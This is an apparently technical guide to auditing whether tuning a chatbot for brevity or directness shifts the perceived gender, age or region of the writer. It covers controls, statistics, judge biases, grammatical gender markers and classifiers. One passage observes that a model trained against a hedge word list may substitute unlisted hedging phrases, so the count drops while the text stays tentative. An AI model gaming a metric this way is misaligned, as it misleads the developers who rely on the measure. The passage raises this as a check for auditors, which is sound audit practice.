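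Another placebo is to train a model on its own answers, as *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) did. The resulting model was far less harmful than one trained on innocuous answers by people, which suggests that new content caused most of the harm and the training process itself caused little. For a style audit, self-training is a weaker placebo than training on ordinary answers from the same source as the direct ones, because the model's own answers lack that source's other peculiarities.

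Edits to human writing also need a placebo, because a language model adds its own stylistic habits to whatever it rewrites. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, some chatbots received the writer's full paragraph and an instruction to "improve" or "rewrite" it without changing its length. Neither instruction asked for a particular style, yet readers' ratings moved by an average of 6.0 points for "improve" and 4.8 for "rewrite". A developer who compared a "make this more direct" rewrite with the human original would attribute changes like these to directness.

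A placebo rewrite might use an instruction such as "Rephrase this, keep every hedge, and keep the length about the same". The developer should then count the hedges to check that the model kept them. A related control rewrites a text twice, first adding a feature and then removing it, to find out which change in wording mattered.

It helps to run a comparison that should show no difference before trusting any of the others. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples of output from the same model. If two batches of baseline answers seem to differ in the gender they suggest, something is wrong with the scoring or the error bars. The earlier method it adapts also included positive controls, which are cases with a known change that the instrument must be able to detect.

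### Prompts, repeated answers and blinding

Because prompts influence the style of the answers, using the same ones for both versions removes a lot of noise. The standard error of the mean paired difference, given in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), is

SE = √(variance of d ÷ n)

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 in both versions, and the scores for the same prompt correlate at 0.8. The variance of d is then 400 + 400 − 2 × 0.8 × 400 = 160, and with 200 prompts the mean of d has a standard error of 0.9 points. With a separate set of 200 prompts for each version, the standard error of the difference in means would be 2.0 points.

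The prompts should cover the topics users actually bring, since removing hedges may change the apparent writer differently in medical advice than in small talk. Röttger and colleagues used 100 propositions from across the political spectrum, all about politics, and they warn that professional or personal writing may behave differently. The shift is worth reporting by topic, with enough prompts in each for a meaningful comparison.

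Several versions of one question count as one question for statistical purposes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* therefore resamples whole questions when it calculates uncertainty. It also cites a 2026 finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

Chatbots answer the same prompt differently each time, so each prompt needs several answers from each version. With K answers per version,

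variance of the shift = (variance of the true shift between prompts + 2 × variance between answers ÷ K) ÷ n

If the true shift varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 5, and repeated answers vary with a standard deviation of 10, going from one answer per prompt to five cuts the bracket from 225 to 65 and nearly halves the standard error. Going from five to fifty only cuts the bracket to 29, so beyond five answers the money is better spent on new prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends repeated answers and advises against reducing the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Changing the temperature may make the model write differently from the one people will use.

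Whoever scores the texts should not know which version each text comes from. Röttger and colleagues did not tell readers who had written the paragraphs and never mentioned AI. Model judges need blinding too. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labels naming a text's author bias their verdicts. A model may also recognise its own style without a label. For this reason, the experiment on guessing writers' native language in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) never had a model classify text it had rewritten itself.

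### When length is part of the treatment

Brevity is the hardest tuned feature to audit because a shorter text gives a classifier less evidence. A simple classifier starts with each group's share of the training data and adjusts the log-odds with each word. Suppose women wrote half the training data, and each word of an assistant's answers lowers the log-odds of "woman" by 0.02. After 100 words the log-odds are −2, a probability of 12%. After 25 words they are −0.5, a probability of 38%. If a developer shortened the answers from 100 words to 25, the probability of "woman" would rise by 26 percentage points, even though each word was as strong a sign of a male writer as before.

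Scores for short texts drift towards the classifier's starting point, which need not be 50%. A classifier that started from PASTEL's 68% share of women would score the same 100-word answers at 22% and the 25-word answers at 56%, so it would label the 25-word answers as women's writing. With short texts, different people's scores would also bunch together near the starting point, which looks like compression, and the classifier would make more mistakes, which looks like signal loss.

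Classifiers struggle with short texts. *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* (2022) reports that accuracy in predicting gender dropped to 66.5% when researchers had only one tweet per person. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) found a similar problem in AI detection. Human texts that a detector wrongly attributed to AI averaged 221 words, compared with 421 for those it classified correctly. The paper attributes these errors to an apparent bias towards answering "AI" when there is little evidence.

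Direct counts of words and phrases can also be distorted by text length. *Authorship identification under domain shift* describes a claim that Shakespeare and Marlowe differed 23-fold in the number of function-word pairs unique to each. The gap vanished when a later scholar compared equal amounts of text. The survey adds that none of the traditional indices of vocabulary richness is truly independent of length, although they were used because they were supposed to be.

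A developer can report the shift at *natural length*, where each version is as long as the model makes it, or at *matched length*, where the two versions are about equally long. If the model was tuned for brevity, the natural-length figure must come first, because it describes what people will receive, and restoring the length would undo the tuning. If a shorter answer leaves readers less sure about the writer, the perceived identity has really changed, but a classifier's drift towards its starting estimate may only be a measurement error. The matched-length figure then helps to explain the result.

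When tuning targets directness or hedging, any change in length is a by-product, so it is best to report the shift at both natural and matched length. If a large shift at natural length disappears at matched length, the cause is probably the change in length itself or the lack of evidence in short texts. Matching length also makes sense when comparing two methods that shorten answers by different amounts.

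The gap between the two can be large. AlpacaEval is an automated test of chatbots in which a model compares answers to 805 instructions. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-4 Turbo to be as concise as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers fell from 50% to 22.9%. Adjusting for length raised it to 41.9%, so about 19 of the 27 lost points were due to length and 8 to something else about the concise answers.

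Their adjustment is a regression that predicts the winner from the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length, then sets the length difference to zero. A version for identity scores would be

dᵢ = α + β × tanh(difference in length ÷ standard deviation of the differences)

The function tanh flattens out for large values, which is appropriate because an extra hundred words matter less when one answer is already much longer. The shift between answers of equal length is α. Ibrahim and colleagues also controlled for length, and the effect of warmth on errors fell only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

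Regression works badly when tuning shortens every answer, because no pairs have equal length and α depends entirely on the shape of the curve. An alternative is to keep only pairs of nearly equal length. *reWordBench* (2025) did this when it re-ran a comparison on answers that differed in length by at most three tokens, which left between 100 and 250 pairs. In a brevity audit, the remaining pairs would mostly come from questions that had short answers anyway. A developer can also give both versions a word limit, but a model may write differently with a limit than without one.

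Truncating the baseline answers to the length of the tuned answers is a useful check on the classifier. If truncation alone moves the score as much as tuning did, there is no evidence that the wording of the shorter answers suggests a different kind of writer. The check is imperfect because it compares the first 25 words of a long answer, which are an introduction, with a complete 25-word answer.

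### Language models as pairwise judges

A language model can also do the scoring. The developer shows it two answers and asks, for example, which is more formal or which sounds more like a woman's writing. The share of comparisons that the tuned version wins is its *win rate*, and 50% means no consistent difference. This method is cheap and works for qualities that nobody knows how to count. But the model's judgments about who sounds like a woman are its version of a stereotype, so they need checking against human readers' judgments before anyone treats them as perceived identity.

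A win rate also measures how often one version wins, not by how much. If the tuned answer has one fewer hedge in every pair, a judge who notices small differences could give it a win rate of 100%, the same as if it had ten fewer.

Judges often choose an answer because of where it appears. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) gave four judges the same pairs in both orders without allowing ties. GPT-OSS-120B reversed its verdict by picking the same position both times in 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in up to 53%. On average, the judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) favoured the answer they saw first, in every language and on every criterion. The bias can also favour the second answer. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 showed signs of position bias in 908 pairs, and in 794 of them it chose the second answer both times.

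Randomising the order stops position bias from favouring either version, but it pulls win rates towards 50%, because the comparisons decided by position become random. Showing each pair in both orders lets the developer count the reversals and set them aside. Some judges also favour long answers, which could easily distort an audit of brevity. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 points more strongly than people did, while Phi-4-mini favoured them 2.0 points less.

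### Thirteen styles in eight models

The study closest to a style-tuning audit uses such a judge. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking a chatbot for one style changes others. To choose realistic styles, they read 125 research papers that gave chatbots style instructions and kept the style words that appeared in at least five. After exclusions, 13 remained: efficient, impartial, expert, helpful, outgoing, friendly, curious, polite, engaging, empathetic, professional, informative and caring.

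The comparison used 100 opening messages from real chatbot requests and 100 from everyday conversations, with each set covering ten topics. Eight models answered them. Six have downloadable weights (from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS families), and two are hosted (GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). The neutral prompt only named the topic, and the styled prompt added a request such as "Please be friendly in your response".

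Each model first answered each message five times with no length limit. To control length, both prompts then specified roughly the average word count of those five answers. This target varied by message and model, which is better than a single limit because some questions need longer answers. The styled and neutral answers were similar in length.

GPT-OSS-120B then judged each styled answer against a neutral one on all 13 qualities, in random order and without ties. As a check, GPT-5.5 rejudged the answers from five of the models. The two judges agreed on 76% of 844,154 comparisons, which is moderate given that chance alone would produce about half. Their average win rates were much closer, correlating at 0.98 and differing by 3.4 points on average. So the averages don't depend much on the choice between these two judges, though both could misjudge what counts as "professional" in the same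 way. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that this is no substitute for human validation.

The results form a grid for each model and type of conversation, with the requested style in the rows and the judged quality in the columns. Each grid has 156 cells that measure possible side effects, excluding the 13 where the style and quality are the same. Across the 16 grids, win rates in these cells differed from 50% by an average of 16.6 percentage points. With this many comparisons, chance would produce a difference of only about 2 to 4 points. In 56% of these cells, the difference was at least 10 points and statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

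Many of these effects are unsurprising, such as friendly answers sounding more polite. Cho and colleagues looked for the ones that go against the meanings of the words. They compared N, the win rate's distance from 50%, with Z, how similar the two words are in meaning compared with the average pair, after putting both on a common scale. The *side effect score* is

|N − Z| × the smaller of |N| and |Z|

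if N and Z have opposite signs and the win rate differs significantly from 50%, and zero otherwise.

For example, when Llama 3.1 8B was told to be friendly in everyday conversation, its answers won only 37.6% of 500 comparisons on professionalism, which gives N = −0.789. "Friendly" and "professional" are closer in meaning than most of the pairs, with Z = 1.467. The score is 2.256 × 0.789, or about 1.78. If position decided 24% of these comparisons, as it did for the same judge on summaries, the model's answers would have won about 34% of the rest, so random ordering may hide part of the effect. For six of the eight models, the loss of professionalism from friendliness had the highest eligible score in everyday conversation.

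The 500 comparisons provide less evidence than 500 independent ones would, because they involve only 100 messages, each with five styled answers and one shared neutral answer. For GPT-5-mini, the top-scoring side effect in task conversations was that professional answers sounded more empathetic. This effect was no longer significant when Cho and colleagues first averaged the results for each message (p = 0.059), and it was in the opposite direction on a new set of messages, with a win rate of 46%.

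An identity audit could reuse most of this design by replacing "which is more professional?" with a question about the writer. It should not reuse the side effect score, which discards every effect in the expected direction. If direct answers sound more masculine, as the stereotype predicts, the developer needs to know that. An audit of brevity would also have to drop the length control, which led Cho and colleagues to exclude "concise", "detailed" and "short" from their list, although "concise" was as common in the papers as "friendly". They tested no demographic qualities, so their results don't show how directness or brevity affects perceived gender, class, region or age.

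### What it costs to undo a side effect

Cho and colleagues also tried to remove the strongest eligible side effect in each of the 16 grids while keeping the style they had asked for. They tried four methods:

- Prompting asks for both qualities at once, as in "Please be friendly but professional".
- Steering adds the internal pattern for the missing quality.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the answers that the combined prompt produced.
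- Preference training teaches it to prefer those answers to the ones that were only friendly.

Steering and training need access to the weights, so these methods have results for 12 grids and prompting has results for 16. Calculating prompting's averages from the published win rates for the same 12 gives a fairer comparison:

| Method | Change in requested style (points) | Correction of side effect (points) | Requested style fell below 50% | Side effect gone |
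|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | −17 | +32 | 2 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Steering | −22 | +19 | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Preference training | −27 | +30 | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −22 | +27 | 2 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

Every method weakened the style that the developer wanted, and prompting, the simplest, did best. Both kinds of training used answers produced by prompting, so it isn't surprising that they did not beat it. Preference training had erratic results. With Qwen3.5 9B in everyday conversation, it raised the win rate for professionalism from 15% to 89% but lowered the win rate for friendliness from 94% to 43%, making the answers less friendly than with no instruction.

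A model judge may rate prompting more favorably than people would. Röttger and colleagues, who used human readers, tried to stop chatbots from making writers' opinions seem more extreme. Telling the chatbots to preserve the writer's stance made no significant difference. The effect fell by 55% when they generated several versions and chose the one that a trained model predicted would cause the least distortion, but writers then preferred the AI's version to their own in 49% of cases instead of 59%. The chosen versions also made writers seem less confident and less clear, because readers associate confidence and clarity with strong opinions.

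Two qualities are hard to separate when the same words express both. Cho and colleagues found that 62% of one model's friendly answers contained exclamation marks where the neutral answer had none. These were much more common when the judge had found the friendly answer less professional (67% against 29%). This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that removing the exclamation marks would make an answer both more professional and less friendly.

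One of their examples suggests that corrections like these could also change who seems to be speaking. A user complains that the teacher should allow more time for an assignment. The friendly version replies like a classmate, "We are all rushing and feeling stressed". After preference training to make it more professional, the model says the deadline is firm and mentions "extenuating circumstances" and "reasonable accommodation", like a school administrator. The judge compared both replies with the neutral one for friendliness and professionalism, but did not rate how old the writer sounded.

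## Counting markers that grammar requires and markers that vary in frequency

A judge like the one Cho and colleagues used compares whole answers, so its verdicts don't show which words made the difference. Counting particular words does, but the same count can mean very different things in different languages. The University of Edinburgh's *Gendered by Design* gives two Polish sentences that mean "I vacuumed the whole floor". A man would normally say "Odkurzyłem całą podłogę" and a woman "Odkurzyłam całą podłogę". The verb ending is a *grammatical marker*, a form in which the language requires speakers to show a category such as gender. An English hedge is only a *frequency marker*, which varies in how often people use it.

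### How much one marker tells

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one group over another. For gender, it is the probability of the evidence if a woman wrote the text, divided by its probability if a man did. Multiplying the odds that the writer is a woman by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose a Polish text contains the verb "zrobiłam" ("I did", feminine). If women use the feminine form for 99% of their past-tense verbs about themselves, and men use it for 1% of theirs through errors such as typos, the likelihood ratio is 99. A reader who started with even odds should then be 99% sure that a woman wrote the text.

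For English, suppose women use 12 hedges per 1,000 words and men use 10 (both rates are invented). A 200-word text would then contain 2.4 hedges on average if a woman wrote it and 2.0 if a man did. If hedges turn up at random at these rates, the ratio for a text with k hedges is

likelihood ratio = (12 ÷ 10)^k × e^−(2.4 − 2.0)

The second factor, about 0.67, is the ratio for a text with no hedges at all. Each hedge then multiplies it by 1.2:

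| Hedges in 200 words | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a woman, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 45% |
| 2 | 0.97 | 49% |
| 3 | 1.16 | 54% |

Deleting all three hedges from a text therefore moves the ratio from 1.16 to 0.67. A text of fixed length would need about 25 extra hedges to provide as much evidence as a single "zrobiłam".

Even this overstates what hedges reveal, because people of the same gender differ a lot in how much they hedge. If individual rates follow a gamma distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with a standard deviation of 71% of the mean, deleting the three hedges only moves the ratio from 1.07 to 0.83. A lack of hedges is also weaker evidence in a short text. For a 50-word text with no hedges, the original formula gives a ratio of 0.90.

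These ratios apply only if the writer chose the words. A reader who knows that a model deleted the hedges should ignore their absence, but most readers of an edited cover letter won't know that one did.

"Zrobiłam" marks the speaker's grammatical gender as feminine, which isn't quite the same as identity. Some non-binary Polish speakers use the neuter "zrobiłom". According to Zaimki.pl's *An overview of Polish nonbinary pronouns*, this form is so rare that listeners wrongly think it's incorrect. A University of Warwick guide to inclusive Polish also lists newer forms such as "chciałxm" ("I wanted"). A count needs a category for these forms, or a script may classify them as masculine or feminine.

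### Finding the forms that refer to the speaker

Counting starts with a parser, a program that labels each word's part of speech, gender, number and person and links it to the words it depends on. Searching for the word "I" is not enough. Dawidek (2026), in *The Limits of BPE Tokenization in Polish*, points out that Polish speakers need not include the pronoun "ja", because the verb ending already shows who is speaking. The forms to look for depend on the language:

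| Language | Shows the speaker's gender | Doesn't show it |
|---|---|---|
| Polish | past and conditional verbs ("zrobiłam", "zrobiłem"), most adjectives | present-tense verbs |
| Italian | many adjectives, past participles after "essere" ("sono andata", "sono andato") | present-tense verbs, most pasts with "avere" ("ho fatto") |
| Hebrew | present-tense verbs ("ani kotevet", "ani kotev"), adjectives | past-tense verbs ("katavti") |

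A system that translates English speech into Italian has to choose these endings. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025), "I" was the most influential word in 36% to 46% of the examples in which the gender flipped, depending on the target language. A parser also has to link the gendered word to the speaker.

Hebrew adds a difficulty because its everyday spelling leaves out most vowels, so "rotzah" and "rotzeh", the feminine and masculine forms of "want", look identical. *MRL Parsing Without Tears* (Shmidman, Shmidman and colleagues, 2024) presents a Hebrew parser that predicts each word's gender, number, person and tense from its context. If nothing in the sentence indicates gender, such a parser may rely on stereotypes and mark the verb as feminine because its subject is a nurse. Labeling these forms "undetermined" is safer.

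The next step is to keep only the forms that refer to the text's own speaker, which excludes quotations and drafts in the user's voice. If a woman asks an assistant to write an apology to her boss, the feminine form "zapomniałam" ("I forgot") refers to her, not the assistant.

Nouns need a separate count from verbs. Wróblewska and Żuk (2025), in *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, explain that feminine Polish nouns for people refer to women, while masculine ones can refer to anyone. A writer who self-describes as a "prawniczka" (lawyer) is almost certainly a woman, but one who uses "prawnik" might be a man or a woman.

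Plurals can mislead in the same way. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces Gemini 2.5's reasoning about a French speech containing "nous sommes heureux" ("we are happy"). Gemini treated the masculine plural as a very strong sign of a male speaker, but French speakers of any gender use that form for mixed groups.

*Did I (she) or I (he) buy this?* (Popović, Lapshinova-Koltunski and Göldner, 2025) provides a ready-made set of labels for whole texts. Linguists read Croatian and Russian translations of 196 product reviews and labelled each translation masculine, feminine, mixed, inclusive (with both endings, as in "dobio/la") or unmarked for first-person gender. They counted neuter forms as errors.

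Two people should label a sample by hand to check the parser and the instructions. Some disagreement between them is normal. In *EuroGEST* (2025), pairs of annotators assigned gender labels to 100 sentences in each of 15 languages. They disagreed on one Russian sentence, six Czech ones and twelve Ukrainian ones.

### Why one number is not enough

The results should include both how often a gendered form occurs and which gender it takes, because tuning can change one without the other. In this invented test, a Polish assistant answers the same 100 prompts before and after tuning for brevity:

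| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total words | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| Masculine forms about the speaker | 90 | 9 |
| Feminine forms about the speaker | 30 | 3 |
| Gendered forms per 1,000 words | 8 | 2.4 |
| Answers with at least one | 60 | 10 |
| Feminine share of gendered forms | 25% | 25% |

The tuned model gives the advice but drops clauses such as "sprawdziłem przepis" ("I checked the recipe"). Most readers now see no verb ending that marks gender, but the shares of masculine and feminine forms are unchanged. A single score, such as feminine minus masculine forms per 1,000 words, would rise from −4 to −1.2 and wrongly suggest that the model was using feminine forms more often.

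Brevity also makes the second number harder to measure. If 3 of 12 forms are feminine, the 95% confidence interval for the feminine share runs from 9% to 53%. This interval assumes that the forms are independent, but forms in the same answer are not. A developer can add prompts that invite the first person, such as questions about what the assistant checked, but should report their results separately from those for ordinary requests.

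Popović and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern. They had three language models translate the reviews, first with a plain instruction and then with a request for gender-neutral first-person forms. Masculine forms dominated with the plain instruction. The request produced many more inclusive forms, along with more errors, but the share of reviews without any first-person gender marking barely changed, because writers can rarely avoid it in these languages.

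One of the few rewordings that avoided a gendered form also made the sentence more direct. "I would recommend" needs a gendered participle in Croatian and Russian, but "I recommend" does not. Polish conditionals have gendered endings too. In Hebrew even "I think" shows the speaker's gender ("ani khoshevet" or "ani khoshev"), as "I'm not sure" does in Italian ("non sono sicura" or "non sono sicuro"). A hedge that reveals little about an English writer may therefore be the clearest evidence of the writer's gender in a Hebrew text, and deleting it could remove the only evidence. This follows from the grammar, but none of these studies tuned a model for directness to see how often it happens.

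### Which gender assistants use for themselves

An assistant that describes its own actions in Polish usually has to pick a gender. Dawidek writes that models often mirror the user's gendered forms or switch gender, but the article's data are about how software splits Polish words into pieces, and Dawidek leaves dialogue to a future study.

The magazine Krytyka Polityczna describes one such switch. A journalist asked ChatGPT for help choosing a cosmetic, and it replied with a feminine form. When asked why, it said that Polish speakers often associate feminine forms with helping and advising. A model's explanation of its own output is weak evidence about the cause, and we can't tell from one conversation whether the switch came from the topic of cosmetics, the journalist's wording or chance.

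The choice can matter to users. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) describes a chatbot that answered young Pakistani women's questions about menstrual health. Its designers gave it no gendered persona, but in Roman Urdu (Urdu in Latin letters) it referred to itself with feminine forms such as "karungi" ("I will do"). One user had hesitated to ask personal questions until she took the chatbot for a woman. Others called it a machine or a robot. The study was small and didn't report how often the chatbot used feminine forms, so it can't show whether the topic influenced their use.

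None of these works provides a rate, though one would be easy to measure. A developer could ask the same questions on several topics in three versions, with the user's verbs masculine, feminine or unmarked, and record both numbers for each. The versions are needed because models respond to the gender of the user's verbs. *Beyond Names* (2026) found that grammatical gender alone could produce up to 76% of the bias in educational recommendations that appeared when prompts included names.

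The test should also run before and after tuning, since fine-tuning can greatly change a model's use of gendered forms. Wróblewska and Żuk trained models to rewrite Polish texts in gender-inclusive language. For Bielik-11B, a Polish model, the F1 score for making the right changes rose from 0.5 to 68.7 out of 100. That task mainly concerned words for other people, and the training targeted gender directly, so the result doesn't show how tuning for brevity would affect gendered forms as a side effect.

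### Japanese pronouns

Japanese first-person pronouns fall between the two kinds of marker. Speakers can leave the pronoun out, and when they include one, they choose from many that convention links to gender, age, region and formality.

Fujii, Seaborn and Steeds (2024), in *Silver-Tongued and Sundry*, tested how ten of these pronouns affect impressions of ChatGPT. They recruited 201 people, 99 from Kanto, the region around Tokyo, and 102 from Kinki in the west. Each person watched ten silent screen recordings of about 30 seconds, one for each pronoun, in random order. In them, "the AI" answered questions about Mount Fuji, discussed sushi or told a story about the seaside. The prompts fixed the pronoun and kept the sentence endings neutral and polite, but the rest of the wording varied slightly. Viewers then chose a gender and an age for the AI and described the kind of person it brought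 to mind.

Most viewers judged the everyday pronoun "watashi" ambiguous or genderless when it was written in kanji (Chinese characters), though some chose feminine. They found it more feminine in hiragana, a phonetic script. A counting program that converts every "watashi" to one spelling would lose this difference. "Atashi" seemed more feminine than either spelling of "watashi". "Boku" and "ore" both seemed masculine, and "ore" no more so than "boku", although Fujii and colleagues had predicted it would be.

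For the other five pronouns, they also sorted viewers' descriptions by formality and region:

| Pronoun | Gender | Age | Formal | Casual | Rural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| watakushi | no clear gender | middle-aged | 124 | 5 | 0 |
| atakushi | feminine | adult | 85 | 9 | 2 |
| uchi | feminine | young | 12 | 69 | 62 |
| jibun | masculine | adult | 69 | 18 | 4 |
| washi | masculine | older | 21 | 49 | 9 |

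So a single word can change a chatbot's apparent age and formality as well as its apparent gender. The evidence on region is much weaker, except for "uchi". Fujii and colleagues count "washi" as rural based on nine descriptions, and only one description of any of the five words was urban. Their predictions about differences between viewers from the two regions also failed, perhaps because they treated Kinki as rural although it contains Osaka and Kyoto.

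Their significance tests also call for some caution. The tests treat all the ratings as independent, but the same people rated every pronoun. They also use the ratings of one pronoun as the expected pattern for another, which inflates the result when hardly anyone chose a category. Fujii and colleagues call some results only indicative. The main gender differences are large enough that these problems probably don't matter.

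Fujii and colleagues set the pronoun deliberately, but tuning for a casual tone might change "watashi" to "boku" unintentionally, and tuning for brevity might remove pronouns entirely. An audit of Japanese text therefore also needs to record how often pronouns appear and which ones.

### Choosing what counts as a hedge

The basic measure for frequency markers is the rate per 1,000 words, which can move in the opposite direction from the raw count. If brevity tuning turns a 200-word answer with three hedges into a 50-word answer with one, the count falls by two-thirds but the rate rises from 15 to 20. With the invented rates for women and men, the likelihood ratio falls from 1.16 to 1.09, so the shorter answer is slightly weaker evidence that the writer is a woman, despite its higher rate. Reporting both the count per answer and the rate avoids this confusion.

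The result also depends on the word list. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) uses a list of 536 terms. Three reviewers judged that 386 of them express uncertainty, 46 express certainty and 104 express neither. If a model replaced every "maybe" with "definitely", its writing would be far more direct, but its total on this list would not change because both words are on it.

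*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a much shorter list of 12 entries, including "might", "perhaps" and "seem", and puts words like "definitely" on a separate list of boosters. It matches only whole words, so "maybe" doesn't also count as "may". It ignores any match with a negation among the three preceding words, which correctly excludes "not clearly" but would also exclude the "maybe" in "I'm not sure, maybe". In the first houseplant reply, the short list would match "might" and "perhaps" but miss "I think" and "a bit".

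No list can identify hedges reliably, because whether a phrase is a hedge depends on context. "I think" often softens a claim, but not when it answers "What do *you* think?" In *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives*, Paige, Soubki and colleagues (2024) annotated hedges in recordings of people retelling a Roadrunner cartoon from memory. They counted "like" unless it was a verb or a comparison, and "just" unless it meant "only". On this count, about 43 of every 1,000 words belonged to hedges. The same speakers hedged most when the story was new to both them and the listener, and least when they repeated it to the same listener. A rate measured in one situation may therefore be a poor estimate for another.

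Paige and colleagues then tested automatic detectors. BERT, a small language model that they fine-tuned on the annotations, found 93% of the hedges, and 88% of the words it flagged were correct. GPT-4o, given three examples, found 85%, but only 61% of its flags were correct. Newer models may make fewer errors, but the kind of error matters as much as the number. At these rates, GPT-4o would correctly flag 85 of every 100 real hedges and wrongly flag 54 other words. If tuning removed every real hedge and left the wrongly flagged words alone, the count would fall from 139 to 54, a drop of 61% when the true drop was 100%. Checking the detector's accuracy on both baseline and tuned answers would reveal this problem.

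### Comparing the whole vocabulary

A word list can only find changes that someone expected. Comparing every word in the baseline and tuned answers can find others, but simple comparisons rank the words poorly. Ranking by difference in rate puts very common words like "the" at the top, because a chance variation that is small relative to their rate is still large in absolute terms. Ranking by ratio favours obscure words that happened to appear in only one set.

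Weighted log-odds with a prior deals with both problems. The prior adds imaginary occurrences of each word to both sets, in proportion to how common the word is in a background collection. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) gives the formula, which in this case is

δ = ln[(t + α) ÷ (T + A − t − α)] − ln[(b + α) ÷ (B + A − b − α)]

where t and b are the word's counts in the tuned and baseline answers, T and B are the total numbers of words, α is the number of imaginary occurrences of this word, and A is the total number of imaginary words. Dividing δ by its approximate standard error gives a score for ranking the words:

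z = δ ÷ √(1 ÷ (t + α) + 1 ÷ (b + α))

Suppose the baseline answers contain 100,000 words and the tuned ones 50,000. With a prior worth 10,000 words, based on the two sets combined, the results for two words might be:

| Word | Baseline count | Tuned count | δ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| perhaps | 100 | 20 | −0.74 | −3.5 |
| compost | 3 | 0 | −2.17 | −0.9 |

"Compost" has the larger log-odds but the smaller z, because three occurrences could easily drop to zero by chance. Without the prior, its log-odds would be minus infinity.

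The size of the prior can change the conclusions. In *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), the prior has the total weight of a single word, which would give "perhaps" a z of −3.7. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* makes the prior as large as all its texts combined, which would give −2.1. In a comparison of thousands of words, the first score would probably stand out and the second might not. A developer should choose the prior before looking at the results.

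Other studies handle rare words more simply. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) adds 1 to each count, however common the word is. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026), which compares scientific abstracts with AI rewrites of them, keeps only words with at least five weighted occurrences in each version. That rule would be a mistake in an audit of hedging because it would exclude any hedge that the tuning eliminated.

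The z-scores also treat every word as an independent draw, but words cluster, so one long answer about compost can contain "compost" ten times. Resampling whole prompts, as for other measures, gives more accurate error bars.

This comparison finds words whose frequency changed, whether or not they suggest anything about the writer. To find the ones that suggest gender, a developer can run the same calculation on writing by women and men, such as the picture descriptions in PASTEL, and look for words that stand out in both comparisons.

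### When the marker is what the developer tuned

A developer who tunes hedges away and then counts fewer hedges has confirmed that the tuning worked. Calling the same drop a shift in gender, because hedges are on a list of feminine-leaning words, counts the treatment as its own side effect. The remedy is to report the tuned feature on one line and the remaining markers on others, as in this invented example:

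| Occurrences per 1,000 words | Baseline | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges (the tuned feature) | 12 | 2 |
| First-person pronouns inside hedges | 5 | 1 |
| First-person pronouns elsewhere | 10 | 8 |
| Intensifiers | 6 | 5 |
| Exclamation marks | 4 | 1 |

Together, these markers fall from 37 to 17, but hedges and the pronouns inside them, such as the "I" in "I think", account for 14 of that 20-point drop. The other markers fall from 20 to 14, and exclamation marks account for half of that drop. A developer who counted all pronouns together would have mistaken the deletion of "I think" for a broader move away from the first person.

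The separate lines don't make the lost hedges irrelevant to perceived identity, which only readers' judgments can establish.

The list may also miss some hedging. A model that has learned to avoid "perhaps" and "might" can write "in many cases" or "one option is to" instead, and the count will fall while the text stays tentative. This is most likely when the developer used the same list to reward the model during training. The audit should therefore include a second list that was not used in the tuning, or have a person mark the hedges in a sample of the answers.

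## Scoring text with demographic classifiers

A developer can use a demographic classifier instead of counting preselected words. The classifier learns which words matter from texts by writers whose gender or age is known. But it learns whatever separates the groups, including what they write about.

The simplest kind is logistic regression. It gives each word in a text a tf-idf score, which is high if the word is frequent in that text and rare in others, and then calculates

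log-odds of "woman" = starting value + sum of (weight × tf-idf score)

Training adjusts the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible. If "perhaps" adds 0.25 and "maybe" adds 0.15 to a text whose log-odds would otherwise be zero, the log-odds become 0.4, a probability of about 60%. Deleting both words returns it to 50%. The usual alternative is to fine-tune a small language model such as BERT on the labelled texts. It can take context into account, but its predictions are much harder to explain than those made from a list of weights.

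### What the probability means

If such a classifier gives an 80% probability that a woman wrote a forum comment, women should have written about 80% of the comments with that score. This holds only when the texts resemble the training data and come from a population with the same share of women.

Suppose a classifier gives a chatbot's answer an 80% probability of having been written by a woman. The number can only measure how much more the answer resembles women's writing than men's, because the answer has no author whose gender could make the number right or wrong. If women wrote half of the classifier's training texts, 80% means that writing like this came from women four times as often as from men.

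Resemblance still matters, because people respond to it. In *A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026), 1,060 American adults chatted with language models whose instructions ranged from "very masculine" to "very feminine". The participants knew they were chatting with an AI, but their average ratings of its gender still followed the instructions. However, readers judge by how they expect women to write, while a classifier compares a text with how the women in its training data wrote. Its scores therefore need to be checked against readers' judgments, just as a model judge's verdicts do.

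### Six models on Reddit

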